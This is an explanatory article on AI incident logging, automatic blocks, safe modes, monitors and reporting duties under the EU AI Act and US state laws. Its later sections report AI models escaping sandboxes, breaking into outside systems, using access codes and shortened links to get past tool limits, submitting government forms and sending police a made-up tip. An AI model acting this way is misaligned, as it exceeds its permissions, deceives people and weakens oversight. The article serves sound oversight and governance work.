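# Incident logs, automatic blocking and safe modes for failing AI systems: design and enforcement

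## What do the rules ask of an AI system that fails?

AI systems fail in use, including systems that passed every test before release. A growing body of law covers recording what a failing system did, stopping it, falling back to a safer way of working, and telling an authority. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and amended in July 2026, addresses all four, though some of its provisions are firm duties and others are closer to suggestions. California has required the companies that train the largest models to report certain failures since January 2026, and New York and Illinois follow in January 2027.

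An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or malfunction causes harm or contributes to it. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a *near miss*. Most official definitions of an incident exclude near misses, but Wei and Heim (2025) include them in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The AI Act and the California and New York laws do not define "incident" on its own, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. These laws define narrower categories that trigger a duty to report: the *serious incident* in the EU and the *critical safety incident* in the two states.

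### A triage tool goes wrong

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks patients waiting in its emergency department by urgency. The tool uses an arrival form on which a clerk enters the patient's age, how they got there and a code for their complaint. A nurse can move anyone up or down the list. The hospital then switches to a new version of the form that uses a different code for breathlessness. The tool has no entry for the new code and scores it as a minor complaint, so it ranks breathless patients too low. One of them waits five hours and ends up in intensive care with lasting damage.

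The hospital has a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches the tool while it runs and raises an alarm when a condition is met. This one counts how often nurses move patients up the list. Its *trip condition*, the measurement that sets off a response, is ten such moves in an hour. On Monday evening the count passes ten, and software stops the rankings from reaching the screen without waiting for a human to decide, which is called an *automatic block*. A block can cover one action, one user, one session or a whole system, and here it covers a single function. The tool is now in a *safe mode*, a reduced way of operating. The screen still shows patients and their complaints in order of arrival, and a nurse ranks the patients by hand on a paper list. Ending all operation of the tool would have been a *shutdown*.

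A person may notice a failure before the automated monitor does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In the hospital, a nurse could easily have been the first to ask why the breathless patients were all at the bottom.

The tool has been writing an *event log* throughout, an automatic record of its inputs, outputs, actions and faults. The hospital copies the log before anyone changes the software, and tells the company that built the tool. The company sends the national authority an *incident report*. The company's engineers go through the log, see that every misranked patient had the same unfamiliar code, and trace the code to the new form. *Attribution* means establishing which component, person or organisation caused an incident, and it is not obvious even in this simple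 case. The hospital changed the form, but the company built a tool that scored an unknown code as minor when it could have raised an error. The company corrects the tool, and the hospital enters the episode in its *incident register*, its list of incidents, findings and remedies.

A law that secures one of these measures does not necessarily secure the others, because each can easily exist without the rest. A tool can keep a log for years without anyone reading it. If the nurses had caught every misranked patient in time, the hospital might have recorded the episode in its own register and reported it to no one outside. The company could also send a report based on a nurse's account and have no log to explain what happened. A block with no safe mode leaves the nurses with a blank screen while patients wait, which may be worse than the faulty ranking. And a nurse who distrusts the tool can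 switch to the paper list even if nothing has blocked the tool.

### What the AI Act requires of the company and the hospital

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, according to *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*. It prohibits unacceptable uses, tightly regulates high-risk uses, imposes mainly transparency duties on limited-risk uses, and largely leaves minimal-risk uses alone. Nearly everything in the hospital story depends on the tool being a *high-risk AI system*. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale, or if its intended use appears on a list of sensitive uses in an annex to the Act.

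The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an almost identical tool, which prioritises patients in an emergency department without clinical assessment or diagnosis, as high-risk. The nurse's power to reorder the patients makes no difference, because classification depends on what the system is for. A tool that estimates healing times so that managers can plan beds falls outside the triage entry. If the triage tool did make clinical assessments, it might well count as a medical device. Its maker would then have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the Act, and medical-device law has its own reporting scheme for injuries.

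Article 3 of the EU AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. But if the hospital puts its own name on the tool, it takes on the provider's duties, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

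The provider must build the tool so that people can monitor and stop it. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, and the log must hold enough to identify risky situations and to follow how the system works after sale. The Act lists what to record only for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily traits, so there is no such list for triage. The provider must also supply the tool so that the hospital's staff can override its output and interrupt it. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

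Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority and any importer or distributor. If it cannot reach the provider, the duty to report passes to the hospital. The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant to the tool's purpose, and the new arrival form might put it in breach of that duty.

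The Monday failure was a serious incident because of the patient in intensive care. Without that patient, there would probably have been nothing to report. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

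The provider then has to report the incident (within 15 days for an injury of this kind), investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a company that wants to patch the tool overnight should contact them first.

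None of these articles requires anyone to fit the monitor that tripped on Monday evening. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it doesn't prescribe how. Providers may use technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans." The closest thing to an automatic block is in Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble, which helps lawyers interpret the Act but creates no duty of its own. It gives the example of mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear or when it leaves predetermined boundaries. The automatic block and the safe mode are therefore design choices, and a provider that sold the hospital a tool with a log and a stop button but no automatic block could probably still comply if it met the robustness requirement another way. The record, the human stop and the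 report are firm duties, which become fully applicable to listed uses such as triage only in December 2027.

### Regulating the use or regulating the developer

The Act covers the triage tool because of its purpose. A *general-purpose model*, such as the ones behind chatbots, has no single purpose, so it is hard to classify under this kind of scheme. The first draft of the Act did not cover such models. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, they were added as generative AI spread rapidly.

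The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, however the models are used. These duties usually apply if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), although the Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The provider must assess and reduce large-scale risks, track serious incidents, and report those incidents to the AI Office.

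If the triage company had built its tool on a model of this kind, the model's provider, the tool's provider and the hospital would all have duties for the same waiting list. They might also answer to different authorities. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendments, the AI Office supervises a system when the same company or group makes both the system and the model it is built on. National authorities supervise most other systems.

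The American state laws that deal with AI failures in this way place their duties on frontier developers. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains one. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU figure, and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The law places no duties on hospitals, or on software companies that only build on someone else's model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The laws address catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from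 causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

SB 53 does not require anyone to report the Monday failure, because no one involved is a frontier developer and one misranked patient is far from a catastrophe. Other American law, such as the law on medical devices, might still apply. But SB 53 does cover some deception by models, which the EU's definition of a serious incident does not obviously include. As Sidhu and colleagues note, a California developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Such reporting duties are very new. In July 2025, Wei and Heim could find only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, that had adopted any duty to report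 incidents with general-purpose AI.

### Flight recorders, brakes and medicines

The basic ideas are much older than AI. Airliners have carried flight recorders for more than half a century so that investigators can reconstruct crashes. Railway air brakes engage when the pressure drops, so a burst hose stops the train, a design engineers call fail-safe. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, governments set up schemes for doctors to report adverse reactions to medicines. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. They concluded that reporting can serve learning or accountability, but that systems that try to do both are rare because people who expect a fine tend to keep quiet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early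 detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the AI Act's reports.

Each of these inherited rules is harder to apply to AI. Monitoring a brake means measuring air pressure, and everyone agrees on how little is too little. Nobody can fully specify a correct triage order, so the hospital has to monitor the nurses' corrections instead. Monitoring is harder still for an *agent*, an AI model that takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step, because it can do far more things. The company may also have sold the same tool to forty hospitals, and a dozen of them may have changed the form in the same week. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether that counts as one incident or twelve. Blocking the tool in one hospital also doesn't protect patients in the others.

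Some developers release *open weights*, meaning they publish the numbers that fix a model's behaviour for anyone to download and run. Under the AI Act, a recall means having a system returned, taken out of service or disabled, and a developer has no practical way to do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer. EU legislators considered this problem in the 2026 amendments, in a recital on the new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. When users get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital gives an open-source release as an example.

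## What must an AI system record, and can the record be trusted?

The engineers in the hospital example found the cause quickly because the tool had logged the complaint code of every patient it ranked. The EU AI Act doesn't mention complaint codes or any other input to a triage tool. Article 12 sets out only the purposes a log must serve, such as letting the deployer monitor the system in use, and the provider works out which events to log for those purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to engineering practice, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The guide suggests logging the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and checking for *drift*, a gradual change in a system's data or performance after release.

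Article 12 contains one list of what logs must record, which applies to cameras that compare passing faces with a police watchlist and to similar systems. The logs must include at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This would help someone whom the police stopped because of a false match. It would be less useful for investigating why the system missed a wanted person, because the minimum record contains no input from searches without a match. That omission may well be deliberate, since a log of everyone who walked past a camera would itself be a surveillance record. The list also leaves out the software version and the score at which the system declares a match.

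Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. "Under its control" probably means that the software company keeps the log if the tool runs on its servers, and the hospital keeps it if the tool runs on the hospital's own machines. It is less clear who must keep the log when a third company's cloud holds everything. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can override the six-month minimum. Six months can also be too short, because a rejected job applicant may take longer than that to discover that a screening tool marked down a whole group of candidates.

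The European Union's July 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed when these three articles apply but not their wording. Listed uses such as triage have until December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A company that sells a triage tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to add a log, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements, possibly including logging, it will limit because product law already gives equal protection.

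### Two unfinished standards

The Commission is relying on technical standards to fill in the detail. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. These standards are late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, but the rest, including the one on logging, were still in development.

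Two draft standards cover logging. The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing one for AI systems in general, and the European body CEN is writing another that connects the international one to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that the international standard had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026, while the European one had only just gone out for comment. CEN plans to publish in May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. Providers would be unwise to wait for it, given the two missed deadlines.

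CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen. This is sensible, because a sensor that stops reporting can matter as much as one that raises an alarm. But the definition covers nearly everything, so the provider still has to choose which events to log. Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability suits the system's purpose and examines the hazardous situations it has identified. If one of these could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until that harm can be identified and attributed. For a triage tool, that could be much longer than six months.

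CEN's definition of traceability is more troubling. It requires enough information to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The hospital's tool would have passed that check on Monday evening even though it was ranking breathless patients too low, because it was the version the company had sold and it was being used to rank emergency patients, as intended. A log that only proved conformity would not have explained the failure. The draft separately requires systems to record events that help analyse hazardous situations, and the hospital would depend on those records.

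ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of the international draft that went to a vote in November 2025, is closer to what an engineer needs. An entry can contain a timestamp, a source, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. Events that should trigger an entry include software errors, possible attacks, human interventions, and inputs outside the range that the system can handle, such as an unknown complaint code. The provider must justify in writing how it chose the events and specify what the system does when the log's memory is full. The drafters admit that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running," which is a fair reason for not fixing a universal list. It also means that a provider may not learn what it should have been recording until the first serious failure.

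### A fixed list for automated cars

Legislators can be more specific when a system does one narrow job. Cars fall almost entirely outside Article 12, because the Act leaves AI in vehicles to vehicle-safety law. UN Regulation 157, part of that law, was adopted in 2020 for systems that steer a car within its lane and control its speed while the driver attends to something else. It requires a *data storage system for automated driving* and lists the events this system must record.

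The car must log when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or reduces or suppresses the driver's input. It must also log the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, a severe fault in the system or the vehicle, and the start of the manoeuvre that stops the car when the driver doesn't respond. Each entry records the event, any reason for it, and the date and time. The storage system must also identify the software version. The data must survive a serious crash and remain retrievable if the main power fails, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation.

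The list can be this short because the record is mainly needed to show whether the person or the system was driving when a crash happened, and a few timestamps can usually show that. To find out why the system failed to see a stopped lorry, an investigator would also need sensor data, which the regulation doesn't require this recorder to store.

Nobody could write an equally complete list for every high-risk use of AI, but a common core of events seems feasible. Triage tools and hiring software, like cars, have version changes, human overrides, alarms, automatic blocks and faults, and Article 12 could have required all high-risk systems to record them.

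### What to record about an agent

Agents need a fuller log, because each step they take can change something outside the model. Suppose the hospital also uses an agent to manage appointments. A receptionist asks it to cancel one consultant's clinic on the 14th, but it cancels every clinic that day and writes to sixty patients. A useful log would record the following.

| Field | What it would contain here |
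|---|---|
| Time | The second at which each step began and ended |
| Identity | The receptionist's account, and a separate identifier for the agent |
| Model version | The exact model and settings in use that morning |
| Instructions | The receptionist's request, the hospital's standing instructions, and any text the agent read on the way |
| Permissions | The agent could cancel any clinic without a second person's approval |
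| Tool calls | A cancellation command with a date but no consultant's name, and the booking system's reply |
| Outputs | Sixty letters, and a message telling the receptionist that the clinic was cancelled |
| Monitor alarms | A warning about bulk cancellations, and the name of the person who dismissed it |

If the hospital recorded only the request and the final message, it would see a reasonable instruction and a reassuring answer. It also needs the tool call, which shows what happened, and the permissions, which show why nothing prevented it. The software that passes commands to the booking system should write these entries, not the agent, because a model's account of its own work can be wrong and an agent that can write to its log may also be able to change it.

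Research on agent incidents supports a record of roughly this breadth. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring to preserve users' interactions with the system, the agent's actions, and any changes to its task or permissions. They also want organisational records, such as changes to the design after release and how they were approved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public information leaves out some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's browser history and written reasoning. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

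Some of this information is hard to record. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers may not be able to monitor the text that users supply to a model, and that the memory systems of current agents, which keep notes from one task to the next, may not support an investigation. If the appointments agent had saved a note three weeks earlier that "cancel the clinic" means the whole day, a log of Tuesday's session alone would show the mistake but not where it came from. The log would need to include each time the agent read or wrote a note. When several agents pass work to each other, the log would also need an identifier that stays with the task.

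Many agents work through a person's ordinary login. If an agent cancels sixty appointments through a receptionist's login, the booking system records that the receptionist cancelled them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another. One digital credential identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third states what the user has authorised the agent to do. If the log includes all three, an investigator can distinguish the receptionist's actions from the agent's and check whether a cancellation went beyond what the receptionist had authorised. The log still can't show that the receptionist understood the delegation, or that nobody had stolen the credentials.

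### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

The organisation that holds a log may also have the most to lose from it. Article 12 doesn't require any protection against later edits. The ISO/IEC draft is better on this point because it describes checks that log data are complete and haven't been tampered with. A *hash chain* is one established way to make such checks possible. It makes changes to entries detectable but doesn't prevent them.

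A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each new hash from the latest entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, entry i is the i-th entry in the log, and h(i) is the hash stored beside it. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

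In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, each entry is a single number, the urgency score out of 100 that the triage tool gave a patient. H adds the previous hash to the score, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero, and the first three patients score 58, 14 and 35.

- h(1): (0 + 58)² = 3,364, so the hash is 364.
- h(2): (364 + 14)² = 142,884, so the hash is 884.
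- h(3): (884 + 35)² = 844,561, so the hash is 561.

The second patient was breathless, and 14 was far too low. Suppose someone at the software company later changes the 14 to 74. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets (364 + 74)² = 191,844, which gives a hash of 844, but the log has 884. The auditor now knows that either the second entry or its hash has changed.

A more careful forger would also replace 884 with 844. The third hash then fails, because (844 + 35)² is 772,641, which ends in 641, but the log still has 561. So the forger has to replace that hash too.

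| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the forgery | Hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 364 | 58 | 364 |
| 2 | 14 | 884 | 74 | 844 |
| 3 | 35 | 561 | 35 | 641 |

The rewritten chain is perfectly consistent, and an auditor with nothing else to go on would accept it. Rewriting a real log of a million entries takes a computer very little time, so the length of the chain is no defence. The defence is to give the latest hash to an outsider. If the company had sent 561 to the hospital on Monday evening, the forged chain ending in 641 would not match it. The hospital suits this role because its interests differ from the company's, though an authority or a commercial timestamping service could do the same job. (The toy function would be useless in practice, since a forger could quickly find other scores that give the same three digits. SHA-256, a common real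 function, has about 10^77 possible hashes.)

If the company sends the hash only once a day, it can rewrite up to a day of entries, or delete the most recent ones, before anyone else has a hash to check them against. Sending it every minute would use almost no bandwidth, because a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long.

Even if the company lodges the chain every minute, this proves only that the entries have not changed since. It doesn't prove that they were true when the software wrote them, or that the software logged every event. If a provider chose not to record complaint codes, for example, its chain would still be intact. Engineers can detect some gaps by having the system write an entry at fixed intervals, so that switching off the log leaves a visible gap. They can also compare the log with an independent record. If the booking system lists sixty cancellations and the agent's log lists one,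 the agent's log is incomplete.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The triage log also records who came to the emergency department, when, and with what complaint. The agent's log might include private letters. Sidhu and colleagues note that organisations try to protect people in such records by replacing names with codes or combining individual data into totals, but that research on de-anonymisation attacks casts doubt on both methods. In a small town, an age, an arrival time and a complaint may be enough to identify a patient.

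Keeping logs for a short time is the simplest answer, and German road traffic law shows how to do it without losing records of the cases that matter. Cars with automated driving functions must store the time and place at which control passes between the driver and the system. The holder must delete these data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act instead requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Extending the period after an accident resolves most of the conflict between the two aims, but it depends on someone noticing the harm in time, so it works well for car crashes but badly for biased hiring. The July amendments partly remedy this by allowing the AI Office to order companies under its supervision to retain the data it needs to check compliance.

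Deleting a patient's entry can also prevent an auditor from verifying a hash chain, because the entry's hash can no longer be recalculated. The usual solution is to store the entry separately and put only its hash into the chain, so that the hospital can erase the entry and the auditor can still verify the rest of the chain. If an entry is short and predictable, someone could work it out from its hash by trying every possibility, so the software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it and erase that number along with the entry.

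Restricting access protects privacy without destroying evidence. The hospital could encrypt the full log and split the key with the company, so that neither could open it alone. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. But nobody can use a sealed log for everyday monitoring, so a hospital would probably want to keep counts, alarms and faults in an open log and patients' details in a sealed one.

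Sealing also helps protect trade secrets. A log of an agent's instructions may contain much of what makes the provider's product worth buying. The provider can give the hospital a hash of each day's instructions instead of the text, and show the text to an authority if something goes wrong. The authority can then use the hash to check that it has received the instructions that were in use. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason not to keep a log, though it is a reasonable one for limiting who reads it.

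The burden of logging depends heavily on what the system handles. The ISO/IEC drafters warn that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. But text logs take up little space. If an agent takes 200,000 steps a day and each leaves 20 kilobytes of text, six months of logs come to about 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Continuous video from a fleet of cars takes far more space, so a company may want to keep only a sample.

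Random sampling can reveal a recurring fault but will probably miss any single event. If a company keeps one log entry in a hundred at random, it has a 1% chance of recording a particular event. For a fault that occurs 300 times, the chance of recording it at least once is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The log would probably have revealed the breathlessness fault after enough patients, but it would almost certainly have lost the entry for the one who ended up in intensive care. A better design records everything in a temporary store that is overwritten after a few days, and saves the whole store permanently when an alarm sounds or a person reports a problem. The ISO/IEC draft leaves room for this design, since it allows a system to log more often during a cyberattack. The company keeps far less data than if it stored every entry permanently, but it loses the evidence of any failure that nobody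 notices before the store is overwritten.

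## How does anyone notice that an AI system is failing?

Runtime monitors detect some failures within seconds. Others emerge when a nurse complains, a company rereads old records, or a victim works out what happened, which can take months.

### Fixed limits and statistical tests

The simplest monitor compares a number with a fixed limit. If the hospital's appointments agent had a limit of ten cancellations per request, the monitor would have tripped at the eleventh of the sixty cancellations. A limit can also rule out a kind of action, such as submitting a form on an outside website. Limits are quick and need little computation, and anyone can check afterwards whether the system crossed one. But they cover only what somebody thought to measure. An agent that cancelled the wrong clinic, with eight patients, would stay under the limit of ten. A limit low enough to catch that mistake would also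 interrupt the receptionist every time a clinic had to be cancelled because a consultant was ill.

A check for unfamiliar inputs would have caught the triage failure before the nurses did. The software needs only a list of the complaint codes it can score, and the first breathless patient after the form changed would have set off an alarm. No such list exists for free text or images, but engineers can measure how far new inputs lie from the training examples and flag any that exceed a set distance. This method misses inputs that look ordinary but that the system still gets wrong.

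Drift tests check many cases together. Suppose the triage tool scores 200 patients a day and normally rates 30% of them as minor. That is 60 patients on a typical day, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. After the form changes, the tool wrongly rates another 18 breathless patients a day as minor, raising the daily count to 78. That is 2.8 standard deviations above normal, so a test with the common threshold of three raises no alarm. After two days the total is 156 against an expected 120, a difference of 3.9 standard deviations, and the test raises an alarm, but the patient who waited five hours is already in intensive care.

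Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would let the company catch the fault on the first day, but it would also cause many more false alarms. If the company tracks 50 quantities in each of 40 hospitals, it runs 2,000 tests a day. Chance alone would produce about 45 false alarms daily, compared with about three at the higher threshold, and a flu outbreak would add more. A drift test would miss rare errors at any sensible threshold, because a tool that misjudges one patient in 5,000 barely changes the totals.

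### A second model as reviewer

No simple measurement shows whether an agent should have sent a particular email, so providers use a second AI model to review the first one's actions. In the layered review that Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones analyse whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed.

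The fast layer can act before any damage occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Reviewing records after the fact depends on someone choosing the right records. In 2026 Anthropic learned that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of what a model read, wrote and did, and found three such incidents. The AI agent that searched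 for the relevant transcripts had missed some. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent the 9.2 million matching transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The transcripts also came from versions of Claude, which may well share the reviewer's blind spots. Models can also behave differently when they detect monitoring.

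### Why most alarms are false

Serious failures are rare, so even a very good monitor can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a provider handles one million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag nine harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9.
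- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly. To make half the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of roughly 110, to about nine in a million.

A failure rate of ten in a million responses is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of published safety findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from the company's own monitoring. The model got round a restriction in fewer than 100 in a million responses (0.01%) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than two in a million (0.0002%). The true rates could be higher, because the figures include only what the monitoring caught.

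The same monitor can look far better in a test than in use if harmful cases are more common in the test. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in experiments where escaping was the only way to solve the task. If 1.5% of sessions were harmful, the monitor in the illustration would raise 13,500 true alarms and 985 false ones per million sessions, so about 93% of its alarms would be real. A company that quotes a figure like this 93% for its monitor should also give the share of harmful cases in the test.

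Whether software should block on an alarm without waiting for a human depends mainly on how much harm a wrongful block does. The monitor in the illustration wrongly flags about 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one it catches, so blocking every flagged session makes sense only if the harm prevented is, on average, more than 111 times as bad as a wrongful block. Refusing one command and letting the user try again might easily meet that condition when the danger is a break-in at another company, but closing the user's account probably would not. If every alarm shut down the whole service, it would stop every 86 seconds on average. Anthropic's classifier can reasonably end a task by itself because it works in a test environment, where a false alarm wastes one test run.

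A second check makes it considerably more likely that a confirmed alarm is real. Suppose a slower model reviews each of the 1,009 alarms, again catching 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the false ones.

| | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Monitor and slower review | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.9 |

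A human could comfortably read 18 alarms a day. But the provider now misses nearly two in ten harmful sessions, and catches the rest only after the slower model has checked them. The figures in the table also depend on the two models making unrelated mistakes. If the same unusual feature of a harmless session triggers both models, many more false alarms will reach the human.

Companies already have more alarms than they can readily review. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to get round monitors. Some cases came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some of the attempts failed, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies,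 so the headline's word "incidents" is too strong for many of them. But someone still has to review a case to learn that it was harmless. At half an hour each, 30,000 cases would occupy about eight people for a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

### Staff, users and victims

People catch failures that monitors miss because they know what should have happened. A nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, whatever code is on the form. This may be why humans reported more than a third of the incidents in the analysis of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. But if the nurse only moves the patient up the list, the failure goes unreported. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing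 so.

Users and victims also have trouble noticing harm that is spread thinly across many people. A rejected job applicant can't see the pattern across all applicants. Sidhu and colleagues think providers and deployers may not be able to detect some diffuse harms either, and must then rely on complaints from the people affected. For a hiring tool, an occasional audit of results by age, sex and ethnicity would probably find more of these harms than complaints or a monitor that checks one decision at a time.

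Public discovery is usually slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 incidents with driverless cars from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports. The average reporting delay was 170 days. A few very late reports may have raised that average, but car crashes are among the most visible AI failures, so less visible ones probably take longer to be reported.

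### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of failures that neither its monitoring nor the people affected had noticed for weeks or months. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. The company's models ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal" and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

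The models were mostly doing ordinary work such as web searches, form-filling and data collection, according to Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the disclosure. When a scientific tool hosted by a university returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview copied code from the university's server and exploited a flaw to run its calculation there. Claude Mythos 5 found an access code in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. When the tool for opening web pages rejected addresses that were too long, several models shortened them, an example of a fixed limit that measures the wrong thing. Anthropic calls most of this *persistence*, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

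The visa applications caused the most public anger. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 of them through the public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. In the tip, the model claimed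 to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

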